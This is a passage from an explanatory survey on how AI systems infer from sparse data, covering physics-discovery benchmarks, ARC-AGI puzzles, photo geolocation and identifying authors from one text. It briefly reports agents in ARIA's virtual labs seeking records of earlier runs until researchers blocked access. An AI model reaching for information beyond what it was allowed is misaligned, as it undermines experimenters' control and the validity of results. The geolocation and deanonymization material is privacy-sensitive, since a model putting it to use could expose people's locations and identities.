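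*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) still uses *NewtonBench*. It counts a law as correct if its form matches, regardless of its constants, and separately tests the law's predictions on 5,000 new inputs. The benchmark is a reasonable test of whether a model can work out an unfamiliar formula from measurements, but a weaker test of whether it can decide what to measure.

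*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) leaves more of that decision to the model. Its basic scene is a room with three movable balls and a purely decorative grey tile, all obeying ordinary physics. Each of the next 14 scenes changes one law. The model has to detect what is odd, and it needs some experiments to rule out a harmless tile.

### Worlds with unfamiliar physics

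In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that *NewtonBench* and similar tests leave out the conceptual part of discovery. They report that the best models solved about 30% of *NewtonBench*'s complex tasks and that even slight noise halved performance. Their own benchmark consists of 22 simulated worlds of moving particles. In some, gravity fades unusually fast with distance or periodically reverses. Others contain invisible particles, several kinds of matter or an extra dimension.

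In each round, the model places test particles, sets their speeds and charges, and chooses when to measure them. The simulator returns their positions and velocities, normally with 5% noise. The model is told that the laws may differ from ours, but not how. When its rounds run out, it has to submit a short written explanation and a program that predicts how particles move.

Each submission receives two scores. The prediction error compares the program's predictions with the true motion of new particles. Always guessing the average position gives an error of about 1. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, awards the explanation up to one point using criteria that experts wrote for that world. To pass, a model needs an error below 0.1 and an explanation score of at least 0.9. Wiemann and his colleagues tested 11 models, each with five attempts per world. The table shows six of them.

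| Model | Explanation | Prediction error | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 22% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.10 | 14.1 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 predicted best, but Claude Opus 4.7 explained slightly better and passed more worlds. Giving GPT-5.5 more than four rounds of experiments made its predictions more accurate but did not significantly improve its explanations. Wiemann and his colleagues suspect that it settles on a law early and then adjusts the numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than GPT-5.5 with two, four or eight rounds, but it kept improving and overtook GPT-5.5 at 16.

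The benchmark also tests whether models benefit from choosing their own experiments. In one version, the particles start in random places, and the model only interprets the results. Both leading models did better when they chose the starting positions themselves, and Claude Opus 4.7 gained more. The open models, whose parameters anyone can download, gained almost nothing. Choosing experiments therefore helps little when an agent does not know what to try. In one failed attempt, the model missed that the force changed over time because it measured at too few moments.

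Experiments can also compensate for noise. In a world with two particles, explanations collapsed once the noise passed 20%. In a world with 26 particles, Claude Opus 4.7 still explained the physics well at 50% noise. According to its logs, it noticed the noise and designed experiments to reduce the effect. Under the limit on formula discovery, tolerable noise grows roughly with the square root of the number of measurements, so 13 times as many particles should allow about 3.6 times as much noise. The result is compatible with this, although the two worlds also differ in their laws.

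The hardest worlds were those with hidden particles, several kinds of matter or extra dimensions. In these, the model has to think of a new possible explanation instead of choosing from those it already has. Wiemann and his colleagues cite a study of agents in eight scientific fields, which found that they ignored evidence in 68% of their reasoning records and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. Such failures don't show how much could be inferred from the data.

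The results have some weaknesses. The judge belongs to the same family as the model with the best explanations, although it rated GPT-5.5 higher at three of the four round limits. Physicists designed the worlds using ideas already in the literature, such as screened forces and dark matter, so a model may recognise an idea from its training even though it has never seen that particular world. The scores come from default settings, and developers have released stronger models since.

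### ARIA's virtual laboratories

In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026), of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ran similar tests outside physics. Their system, Albert, divides the work among several copies of a language model. One explores, one proposes theories, one chooses the next test, one carries it out, and one condenses the notes when they become too long.

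Albert can spend up to 24 hours in each of five virtual worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five hidden rules and three to six instruments. GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found all the causal rules but only two of the chemistry rules. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in any of the other three worlds, so GPT-5.5 found at most about 18 of the 25 rules overall.

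The scoring is generous because it uses the best of three runs and does not penalise false rules. A model with a 50% chance of finding a rule in one run has an 88% chance of finding it at least once in three runs. ARIA keeps the rules secret to keep them out of training data. This makes recall an unlikely explanation for the successes, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how strange the rules are.

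In early runs, some agents looked for records of previous attempts. Rowstron and Chadha point out that this is a sensible way to find evidence but ruins a comparison between independent runs, so they blocked access to the records. An experimenter can also easily miscount the information such an agent has. An agent that reads someone else's log may appear to have discovered a rule from three experiments when it used the results of three hundred.

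In a separate task, agents had to mix 40 compounds into the best possible alloy. Each experiment after the first 15 reduced the score. Even if every compound had a simple, independent effect on a property, estimating all the effects would take 41 experiments, one for each compound and one for the baseline. An agent that stops sooner must rely on assumptions, for example that only a few compounds matter. When the agents could write their own programs, those using Gemini 3.1 ran about 159 experiments on average, and those using GPT-5.4 about 35. The Gemini agents found the best materials on average, but their extra experiments greatly reduced their scores. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) reports that extra software and memory brought "almost no automatic benefit".

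### From equations back to prediction

These benchmarks reward finding an explicit law, which has become unusual in scientific AI according to *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*. The paper describes human physics as moving from predicting patterns, as in Mayan astronomy, to formulas such as Kepler's, and then to theories based on principles, such as relativity. AI seems to have moved in the opposite direction. Early programs such as BACON and Eureqa searched for equations, while the best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold for protein shapes and GraphCast for weather, predict very accurately without producing an explicit law.

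The orbit model fits this description well, as does the comparison by Fajardo-Fontiveros and his colleagues, in which the neural network did worse than the formula when there was little noise. The paper also points out that pure predictors do best when data are plentiful, while new theories in physics have often begun with few or misunderstood observations. In that situation a formula can extrapolate beyond the measured range, where a predictor has no data to interpolate between.

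The argument is weaker, though, as a description of what AI can do. The paper attributes the trend to incentives and practical choices, and stresses that it is not a law. People wanted accurate protein shapes and forecasts, so they built systems to provide them. The leading models in *DiscoverPhysics* write explicit laws when asked, and in half of the worlds Claude Opus 4.7 found a law that also passed the test of explanation. The paper's own list of equations found by AI includes formulas that language models derived for particle collisions.

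The paper's claim that no AI has yet introduced a successful new principle or mathematical framework in physics is harder to dismiss. Its example of such a step is general relativity, which it argues Einstein did not build from data on Mercury's orbit. That is true, but his principles condensed a great deal of other data. The paper also concedes that some subjects may have no simple underlying law, in which case accurate prediction is the best anyone can get. Nobody knows whether a short formula exists for a protein.

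The paper recommends using invented worlds to separate two explanations for the lack of new theories. If AI systems can find simple laws in such worlds but not in ours, the remaining laws of nature may be too complicated or too hard to test. But in an invented world, the system knows that there is a law to find, that it probably differs from the familiar one, and that the available instruments can reveal it. A system could succeed under those conditions and still fail in real physics because it never suspected that anything was missing. In 1907, for example, most physicists thought an undiscovered planet could explain any apparent problem with Newton's gravity.

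## Puzzles whose rule must be found from a few examples

The ARC-AGI puzzles test inference from sparse data more directly than simulated worlds do, because the solver cannot ask for more data. Each puzzle usually has two to six pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and must produce the second. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver gets two guesses, and a guess counts only if the grid's size and every cell are correct.

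AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner turns priors and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. By this definition, a high score alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can raise the score with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A fair test therefore needs tasks that are new to everyone who takes it, and it must specify what they may know beforehand.

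### Many rules fit the same pairs

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, describe a puzzle called "Bounding Box". In each pair of grids, the first shows an irregular light blue shape on a black background. The second is the same, except that the black cells inside the smallest rectangle containing the shape are red.

If the new grid is ten by ten and each cell can be any of ten colours, a cell takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits and the whole grid about 332 bits. A random guess is then right one time in 10¹⁰⁰. (*MADIL* (2025), which presents a program that solves these puzzles by looking for short descriptions, uses this formula and adds a few bits for the height and width.) Someone who notices that only black cells change, and only to red, has one yes/no choice per black cell, or about 80 bits if the shape covers 20 cells. If the red and light blue cells together always form a rectangle,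 there are at most 3,025 possibilities, or less than 12 bits. If it must also be the smallest such rectangle, only one possibility remains.

At every step the solver assumes that what held in the examples will hold in the new grid, which the examples cannot prove. A rule that fills the rectangle for every input except the new grid, where it outputs an arbitrary picture, also fits all the pairs. There is such a rule for each of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers, so the pairs alone exclude none of them. A preference for short rules eliminates such rules, because the exception has to specify the picture, which can take up to 332 bits.

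Simplicity is less help with sensible rivals. Here are three:

- Fill the smallest rectangle that contains all the light blue cells.
- Fill a separate smallest rectangle around each connected piece.
- Turn a black cell red if there is light blue somewhere in its row and somewhere in its column.

All three rules produce the same grid as long as the shape is in one piece. Suppose the new grid contains two pieces, one spanning rows and columns 1 to 3 and the other rows and columns 6 to 8. A single rectangle around both pieces covers 64 cells, separate rectangles around each cover 18 in total, and the row-and-column rule covers 36. Most people would probably choose one of the first two, depending on whether they saw one object or two. Few would think of the third, even though it is about as short as the others in a language whose basic terms are rows and columns.

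### Knowledge that people share

Chollet based the puzzles on core knowledge, the term developmental psychologists use for assumptions that people are born with or acquire very early. Liao and Gu list four kinds: objects do not vanish without reason, some objects pursue goals, people can count and compare small numbers, and people can recognise a shape when it is mirrored, rotated or repeated. According to *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023), the puzzles require no acquired knowledge beyond this.

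People do well on these puzzles. Liao and Gu cite measurements in which the average person solved 76.2% of the 400 training puzzles, the easier half of the first version, and an expert solved 98.5%. People do well mainly because people also wrote the puzzles. A rule that a human solver finds natural is likely to be the one the human writer had in mind, much as the people who solved the supposed alien files used the same number formats as the people who made them. An intelligent being that did not divide the world into objects could reason perfectly and still choose the wrong rule.

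The core knowledge on Chollet's list is hard to define precisely. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) calls it "enormously open-ended", because even what counts as an object can depend on context, such as whether the shape in two pieces is one object or two.

With a suitable vocabulary, though, three pairs hold plenty of information. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) works through one puzzle in a language for describing grids. Without a rule, the output grids take about 171 bits to describe (not counting the tenfold weight that the program gives to every example). A rule of about 54 bits reproduces them exactly. There are at most 2⁵⁴ rules of that length, and if the wrong ones behaved at random, the chance that any of them matched all 171 bits would be about 1 in 2¹¹⁷. By this count the pairs should determine the rule as firmly as a long ciphertext determines its key.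 But close relatives of the right rule don't behave at random. The three rectangle rules, for instance, agree on every example by construction.

### A solver that sees one puzzle

CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu built at Carnegie Mellon University, learns from nothing except the puzzle it has to solve. Like Solomonoff induction, it prefers short programs. The aim is the shortest program that prints the whole puzzle, with anything at all in the missing grid. Trying programs one by one would take far too long, so Liao and Gu consider only programs with the following steps:

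1. A random-number generator, started from a number called a seed, produces a list of numbers, z.
2. A small neural network turns z into a probability for each colour in each cell of every grid.
3. A second seed picks the actual colours so that all the known grids come out exactly right. The missing grid can come out in any way.

The seeds account for most of the program's variable length. An outcome with probability p takes about 1/p tries to hit, and writing down the number of the successful try takes about log₂(1/p) bits. The length is therefore roughly

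bits needed to specify z + log₂(1 / probability of the known grids)

Searching for the actual seeds would take exponential time, so CompressARC only calculates how long they would be. It then reduces this length by gradient descent, making small adjustments to the network's weights and to the distribution z is drawn from. After 2,000 steps, which take about 20 minutes on one graphics card, it submits the two answers that came up most often, giving more weight to higher-confidence answers.

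Although the formula does not include the missing grid, the network treats all the pairs alike, so a rule that shortens the description of the known grids also fills in the unknown one. On "Bounding Box", the network was still colouring black cells at random after 50 steps. After 100 steps the red cells stayed roughly within a rectangle, and after 150, about a minute and a half in, it had found the answer. When Liao and Gu inspected z, they found a value for each row and column that tracked the number of light blue cells in it. This looks more like the row-and-column rule than like a box around an object, though they could not tell how the network finds the borders.

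CompressARC solved 20% of the first version's 400 evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles. An ordinary neural network under the same restrictions solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. With 1,000 guesses per puzzle, CompressARC would have solved 33.75%, so it often produces the right answer but ranks it too low. On the harder second version it scores about 4%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the foundation's annual competition, calls CompressARC's generalisation "remarkable" for such a compact network.

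### Where its prior comes from

A system without training data still has a prior, and Liao and Gu put a lot of work into CompressARC's. Their network treats a puzzle the same way when its colours are swapped or its grids are rotated or flipped, and it has operations for moving information along rows, columns and diagonals. They used the training puzzles to improve this design, so some knowledge of typical puzzles entered through their choices. Because of what they left out, CompressARC cannot count or simulate an agent, which means it lacks two of the four kinds of core knowledge. It also cannot copy or rotate a shape.

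CompressARC is also less like Solomonoff's method than its goal suggests. It looks for one program in a narrow family instead of averaging over every program that fits, and its search sometimes gets stuck. In some runs on another puzzle, z lost information that the solution needed, and the network typically never recovered. The description length that CompressARC minimizes also leaves out the network's 76,000 weights. Even at one bit each, these would take 76,000 bits, while a puzzle of seven 10-by-10 grids contains at most 2,325. Liao and Gu admit that the omission is "somewhat reckless". The network's design may contribute as much to the good answers as the search for a short description does.

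### What learned priors add

Other systems show what happens when the learner has seen more than one puzzle.

| System | Learned from | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | The puzzle itself | 20% | about 4% |
| Vakde's model | ARC puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| Cognizant's model | ARC puzzles | about 76% | about 17% |
| GPT-6.2 | Very large general collections | 98.5% | 95.8% |

*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model that Mithil Vakde, an independent researcher, trained for an hour and a half on a single graphics card. He included the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles in the training data but hid the answers. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that the IT company trained from scratch on ARC data in about four hours. Both models are versions of the kind of learning program that powers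 large language models, but neither was trained on text from the internet.

On the first version, a model that has practised on similar puzzles closes most of the gap between CompressARC and the best systems. On the second, such practice helps little, and broad training seems to matter far more. However, the systems in the table differ in more than their training. Cognizant's model is about a thousand times larger than CompressARC, and a larger network can express rules that CompressARC cannot. GPT-6.2 is larger still and can reason at length about a single puzzle. Liao and Gu also mention a program that searches through combinations of hand-written operations. Like CompressARC, it learned from no data, but it scored 40% on a private set of puzzles, twice CompressARC's score on the public ones. So part of the gap between CompressARC and trained systems comes from priors its designers left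 out, and better hand-built priors could close that part.

### Verified scores from 2024 to 2026

The public evaluation puzzles and their answers are on the internet, so a developer can tune a system to them. ARC Prize tests commercial models on puzzles it does not publish. The table lists some of those results, all from models with broad training.

| Date | System | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Cost |
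|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 87.5% | – | – | over $200 per puzzle |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – | $2.20 per puzzle |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | – | 54% | – | $30 per puzzle |
| March 2026 | Every leading model | – | – | below 1% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | – | – | 62.7% | $26,098 in total |
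| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | – | – | 99.9% | $18,817 in total |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | – |

The autumn figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*. At least five models from three companies scored exactly 98.5% on the first version. Perhaps the few remaining puzzles have a faulty answer or more than one natural rule, but that is a guess.

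The third version, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the pairs with small games that come without instructions. A player has to discover by trial and error what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs, so it measures how much experience learning takes. About 500 members of the public set the human standard, and people can solve every game. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at the launch, although by then the first two versions were effectively saturated. Less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had one score of 62.7% and another of 99.9%.

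The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the Standard harness a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The Next Web points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result in the Standard harness, so memory made more difference than effort.

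Critics told Live Science that the headline score rested on a proprietary adapter that rival developers cannot use. The objection is fair if someone compares Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still eight times Sol's score. The adapter gives no hints about the games. A model that forgets why it made its last move has to gather the same information again, so the Standard score partly measures forgetting. The adapter result is therefore more relevant to how much a reasoner can infer from a few observations. ARC Prize reports both scores and holds that a future general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness.

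### Few examples, long preparation

Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gets from a given amount of data. Counting only the data in the test itself, the best models are now at least as efficient as people. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It wrote itself a compact notation for the objects and rules of each game, which suggests that it worked out the mechanics rather than just searching blindly. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay people for about 1,470 attempts at a game at ARC Prize's rate of $12.78 each.

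The scores are much weaker evidence of a model's efficiency over its whole history. Chollet's definition counts experience, and these models have read a large part of the internet. Many developers also train on puzzles of the same type. The winner of the 2025 competition reached 24% on the second version at $0.20 a puzzle after training on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles. Such practice gives a model ready-made operations. If it knows 1,000 of them, a rule that combines three takes about 30 bits to specify, and a few pairs of grids can easily identify it. A solver without them has to build each operation first, so its description of the rule is much longer and it needs more examples.

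Results from smaller models suggest that this kind of preparation can be narrow. In November 2026 Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the second version and 2.55% on the third. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. The gap may come from practice with pairs of grids, or from the fact that poor memory and planning hurt performance in a game but not in a puzzle on a single page. ARC Prize observed that the leading models tend either to grasp a game and play it about as efficiently as people, or to fail, so a small gain in ability could produce a large jump in the score.

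People start with a lot of knowledge too. Evolution and childhood gave them their core knowledge, and nobody knows how many bits that amounts to, so we can't say whether people or AI systems have had more experience in total. The puzzles also favor solvers with human habits of thought, because people chose the rules. The laws of nature weren't chosen that way, and benchmarks with invented physics test that situation somewhat better. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, and notes that its own games, unlike the real world, have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals.

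Vakde argues that the benchmark is still far from solved as a test of data efficiency if developers don't use large language models, large numbers of artificial puzzles or hand-built human knowledge. He thinks it suits this purpose because it has only about 1,000 puzzles, and the training puzzles contain every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles. Cognizant's model keeps to most of these limits, though its design reflects the structure of the grids. Eight such models together score about 80% on the benchmark's first version and 22% on its second.

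## Finding a place or an author from one photograph or text

Inference from very little data works best when the answer is on an existing list, such as a place on the map or the name of a living person. Singling out either one takes few bits. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so identifying one square kilometre takes about 27 bits (log₂ 149,000,000 ≈ 27.2), and identifying one living person takes about 33.

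A photograph or a paragraph can hold far more information than that. One frame of the apple film took up about 22 million bits before any allowance for redundancy and noise, and a 125-word passage carries roughly 900 bits at 1.5 bits per letter. A viewer can therefore work out where a picture was taken even if only one bit in 800,000 depends on the place, provided the viewer knows how it depends. Recent tests suggest that AI models can do this far more often than most people would have guessed. These tests are some of the best evidence for the view that people waste most of the information in their data.

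### Six photographs with few clues

GeoGuessr is an online game in which players guess where a random Google Street View picture was taken. In April 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's o3 model had named the exact California beach in one of her photographs. Sceptics suspected that it had read hidden data in the image file, remembered her from earlier chats or traced her internet address. In *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander checked these explanations with six pictures that offered few clues.

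The first picture came from Street View, and the others were old photographs of his own that were not online. He took a screenshot of each, pasted it into a drawing program and saved it again, which removes the metadata. He also mirrored every picture to make it harder to match with a stored copy. All but one were taken more than a thousand miles from where he was, so his IP address and earlier chats would have helped little.

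| Picture | True place | o3's first choice | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, empty grassland | Near Amistad, New Mexico | West of Muleshoe, Texas | 180 km |
| Rocks and a home-made flag | Trail above Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep | a few km |
| A student's room | Rohnert Park, California | Columbus, Ohio | 3,400 km |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest | 3,000 km |
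| Brown river water | Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | Ganges near Varanasi, India | 1,800 km |
| The house with that lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota | 850 km |

Alexander gives the first distance, and the last four are approximate straight-line distances between the places. A circle with a radius of 180 km covers about 100,000 square kilometres, or one part in 1,500 of the Earth's land, so o3 got about 10.5 bits from a picture of grass and sky. For the rocks in Nepal, o3 gave its own margin as 8 km, which works out to about 19.5 bits.

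Some of those bits probably came from knowledge of where people like to take pictures, not from the rocks. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* includes the objection that a person who plants a fantasy flag in the high Himalayas is probably close to Everest. Alexander doubts that o3 reasoned this way, because its written reasoning was about the trail and not the base camp. o3 also recognised the upper slopes of Mount Fuji from a similarly vague picture, but it missed Mount Olympus in all five guesses and listed it third only after seeing the whole photograph.

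Other readers had mixed results. One tried ten photographs, and o3 located two exactly, one to within 1 km and one to within 3 km, though two of these four took a follow-up question. The other six errors ranged from 230 to 10,500 km, the largest for a scene in Illinois that o3 placed in Japan. The median error was about 255 km and the mean about 2,100 km. This reader concluded that o3 does best at tourist destinations, which Alexander thought was the most useful rule of thumb. Another reader's photograph showed a mountain landscape in Kyrgyzstan, which o3 placed in Colorado.

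### Medians and means

Larger studies have measured the same skill in many models. The table converts each median error into bits by comparing the area of a circle of that radius with the Earth's land area. This treats every square kilometre as equally likely beforehand, which overstates how much the models infer, because people take most photographs in a small part of the world.

| Test | Model | Median error | Mean error | Bits |
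|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 private photographs | o3 | 0.9 km | – | 26 |
| 200 public photographs | o3 | 83 km | 441 km | 13 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 157 km | 646 km | 11 |
| *Not Where You Think* | Gemini 3 Flash | 9 km | 521 km | 19 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 29 km | 1,321 km | 16 |
| *GeoAgent* | Gemini 3 Flash | 5 km | – | 21 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 688 km | – | 7 |
| | Human reference | 996 km | – | 6 |

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected the private photographs themselves for *From Pixels to Places*, so none of the ten models they tested could have seen them in training. They also used 6,152 street scenes from 396 cities and 2,929 pictures of places in the United States. Goedecke took the public photographs from three websites for *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*. He found that Piper's long instructions, which many people had credited for her results, made o3 slightly worse. *Not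 Where You Think* (2026) and *GeoAgent* (2026) contain newer results. In *GeoAgent*, the models could move through street views and look around, which gave them more information than one photograph does.

o3 is 13 bits better in the first row than in the second, so the choice of pictures can matter more than the choice of model. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 came within 25 km on 38% of one set of images and on only 18% of a harder set. Gemini 3 Flash came that close on 21% and 10% of the same sets, but on 58% of the images in *Not Where You Think*. On the easier set, Gemini came within 2,000 km only 29% of the time, so many of its answers may have been unusable for some reason other than the difficulty of the images.

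Several common test sets favour the models. Li, Yu and their co-authors manually removed street scenes with too few clues, which raises the average score. *Pinpoint* (2026) points out that three standard sets come from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that over-represents English-speaking and densely populated places. Its own system, among the most accurate, had a mean error of 743 km on a large collection of street views. According to *Where on Earth?* (2025), models score up to 42.7% higher in some regions than in others.

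A few very large misses raise the mean errors above the medians. Of Goedecke's 200 photographs, o3 placed 109 within 100 km of their true locations and missed 18 by more than 1,000 km. The median error of 83 km is a fair summary of a typical guess, but the guess for any one photograph could be on the wrong continent.

### Where the bits come from

Suppose a photograph shows a shop sign in Thai. Thailand covers about 513,000 square kilometres, or 1/290 of the Earth's land, so the sign provides about 8 bits of information about the location. Left-hand traffic and tropical trees would add almost nothing, because both are expected in Thailand. The information from several clues adds up fully only when the clues are independent. Nine independent clues that each cut the remaining area to an eighth would narrow the Earth's land to about one square kilometre.

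Most of o3's stated clues are much weaker than a sign. For Piper's beach it cited the colour and grain of the sand, the surf, a kite's design and the grey winter sky. For the plain it cited the type of grass, the colour of the sky and the fact that few places are so flat. A viewer who can estimate the date and time can use the length of a shadow to narrow down the latitude. Camera traits also help. From a laptop and the grainy, low-resolution image, o3 dated the student's room to between 2000 and 2007, and Alexander had taken the picture around 2005. Expert human players learn road markings, utility poles and even which of Google's cars covered which region.

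These clues help only a viewer who has seen the places. Tan sand suggests California only to someone who knows what sand looks like on many other beaches. The models learned such connections from very large numbers of pictures and descriptions, so their data is sparse only at the last step, when they locate a single photograph.

The river picture shows how specific this knowledge can be. At first o3 ranked the Mekong fourth, because dams upstream now trap silt and parts of the river have turned from brown to blue-green. After Alexander told it that the picture was from 2008, it moved the Mekong to first place. It still chose a spot near Phnom Penh, roughly 1,100 km in a straight line from where the picture was taken (over a thousand miles, according to the post).

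It is unclear how much reasoning adds to this knowledge. The computer scientist Daniel Kang suggested to Alexander that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on many tasks of this kind, since the answers are easy to check. Alexander replied that older models with less of that training did almost as well on one benchmark. Goedecke's result fits Kang's suggestion better, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are newer than o3 but did worse. *Where on Earth?* found that longer reasoning and web searches did not reliably help when a picture had few clues.

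It is also unclear how far the models exceed people. Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr expert, lost to o3 only narrowly, and a few of his readers beat it. Alexander thinks Patterson's pictures were too easy to reveal differences between the best players, since about half contained visible place names. But Alexander was somewhat reassured that o3 seemed to use clues a person could understand.

### Four places and four times

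*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that a ZIP code, a birth date and a gender single out 87% of the US population. There are about 40,000 ZIP codes, 29,000 birth dates in an 80-year span and two genders in such records, which makes about 2.3 billion combinations, or 31 bits. Picking out one American takes 28 bits. Some people still share a combination because some ZIP codes hold far more people than others.

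In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people. Each point in the records gives the antenna that handled a phone and the hour. Four points chosen at random from a person's records were enough to single out 95% of the people. Singling out one person in 1.5 million takes log₂ 1,500,000 ≈ 20.5 bits, or about 5 bits from each of four independent points. A point shared by one person in 35 would supply that much, and few antennas handle so large a share of a country's phones in one hour. Some people remain hard to separate because they live and work near each other and so share many points.

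*The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* tests whether people are harder to identify in a larger dataset. Three location points singled out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000 and 93% in a dataset of a million, although two points singled out only 69%. Sparse records protect people more than a larger dataset does. In *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research Using Mobile Phone*, four points singled out only about 75% of people in Shenzhen, China, where many phones made few calls, and further points raised this to no more than about 80%.

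The 95% are people whose four points match nobody else's in the records. To learn who one of them is, someone still needs four of that person's places and times from another source, such as dated photographs or a diary.

### Naming the writer of a text

Piper later ran a similar test on her own writing. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, she reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the most likely author of 125 unpublished words from the opening of a column on television and politics. OpenAI's and Google's models guessed other writers. Claude also identified her from a school progress report, about 500 words of a fantasy novel, and an essay she had written for a college application 15 years earlier. She got the same result with the model's memory switched off and on a friend's computer.

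One reader suggested that the model had learned that Piper often asks AI models to guess authors, so she would be a good guess for any text. This could explain part of her result, because the model would need fewer bits from the text if its prior already favoured her. It cannot explain the results for thousands of other writers in Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*. They gave several models one text at a time, without web access, a list of candidates or writing samples. Their main test used 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for a machine learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names were ever public, so no model could have memorised them.

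| Texts | Claude Fable 5.2 named the right author |
|---|---|
| Anonymous conference reviews | 55% |
| Reviews for *Nature* journals | 78% |
| New papers on language processing (any co-author) | 46% |
| Reddit comments, all | 31% |
| – by users with over 500 posts in that forum in a year | 69% |
| – by users with none | 2% |
| Stories by authors without a profile on the book site Goodreads | 4% |

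The figures for *Nature* reviews and papers exclude texts that a detector labelled as AI-written. Other models did worse on the conference reviews, from 49% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Only specialists write such reviews, so a reader does not start from all 8.2 billion people. If there were 100,000 plausible reviewers, identifying one would take about 17 bits, and the subject of the review provides some of those. Desai and colleagues measured the subject's contribution using 34 new papers. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords for each paper and asked for two researchers who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases. With the title and abstract it did so in 53%, and when it read the full text and had to name the author, it succeeded in 76%. Much of the information is therefore in the choice of subject, and the rest comes from details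 of argument and style.

Reviewers who cite their own papers are easier to identify. In 1,559 public reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who did this and 17% of those who did not. Only 106 of the reviews contained such a citation, so self-citation explains a minority of the successes.

Longer texts make authors easier to identify, just as they make ciphers easier to solve. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. But the passage from Piper's column was already long enough to identify its writer, unlike the 13 symbols of the Zodiac killer's name, which are too few to solve reliably. The passage contains roughly 900 bits, and at most 33 of them need to depend on the writer to distinguish one person from everyone else alive.

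Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 only a person's name and asked how familiar it was with that person. Its answer was the strongest predictor of success. The model identified 76% of reviews by the people it rated as most familiar and none by those it rated as unknown. More reasoning helped most for people between these extremes. For Reddit users the model knew a little about, accuracy rose from 8% to about 40% when it could reason for as long as possible, even though the text and the model's memory were the same.

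Like o3 with its photographs, the models can give reasons for their choice of author, but the reasons are less reliable than the choice. When Piper gave Claude a review of an old film, it named her and explained its choice by claiming that effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their money and time, famously love that film. She doubts that they do. Desai and colleagues found that about 96% of the factual claims they could check in four models' explanations were true, but a true claim about a writer may still have played no part in the guess.

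### Matching accounts, and the cost of false matches

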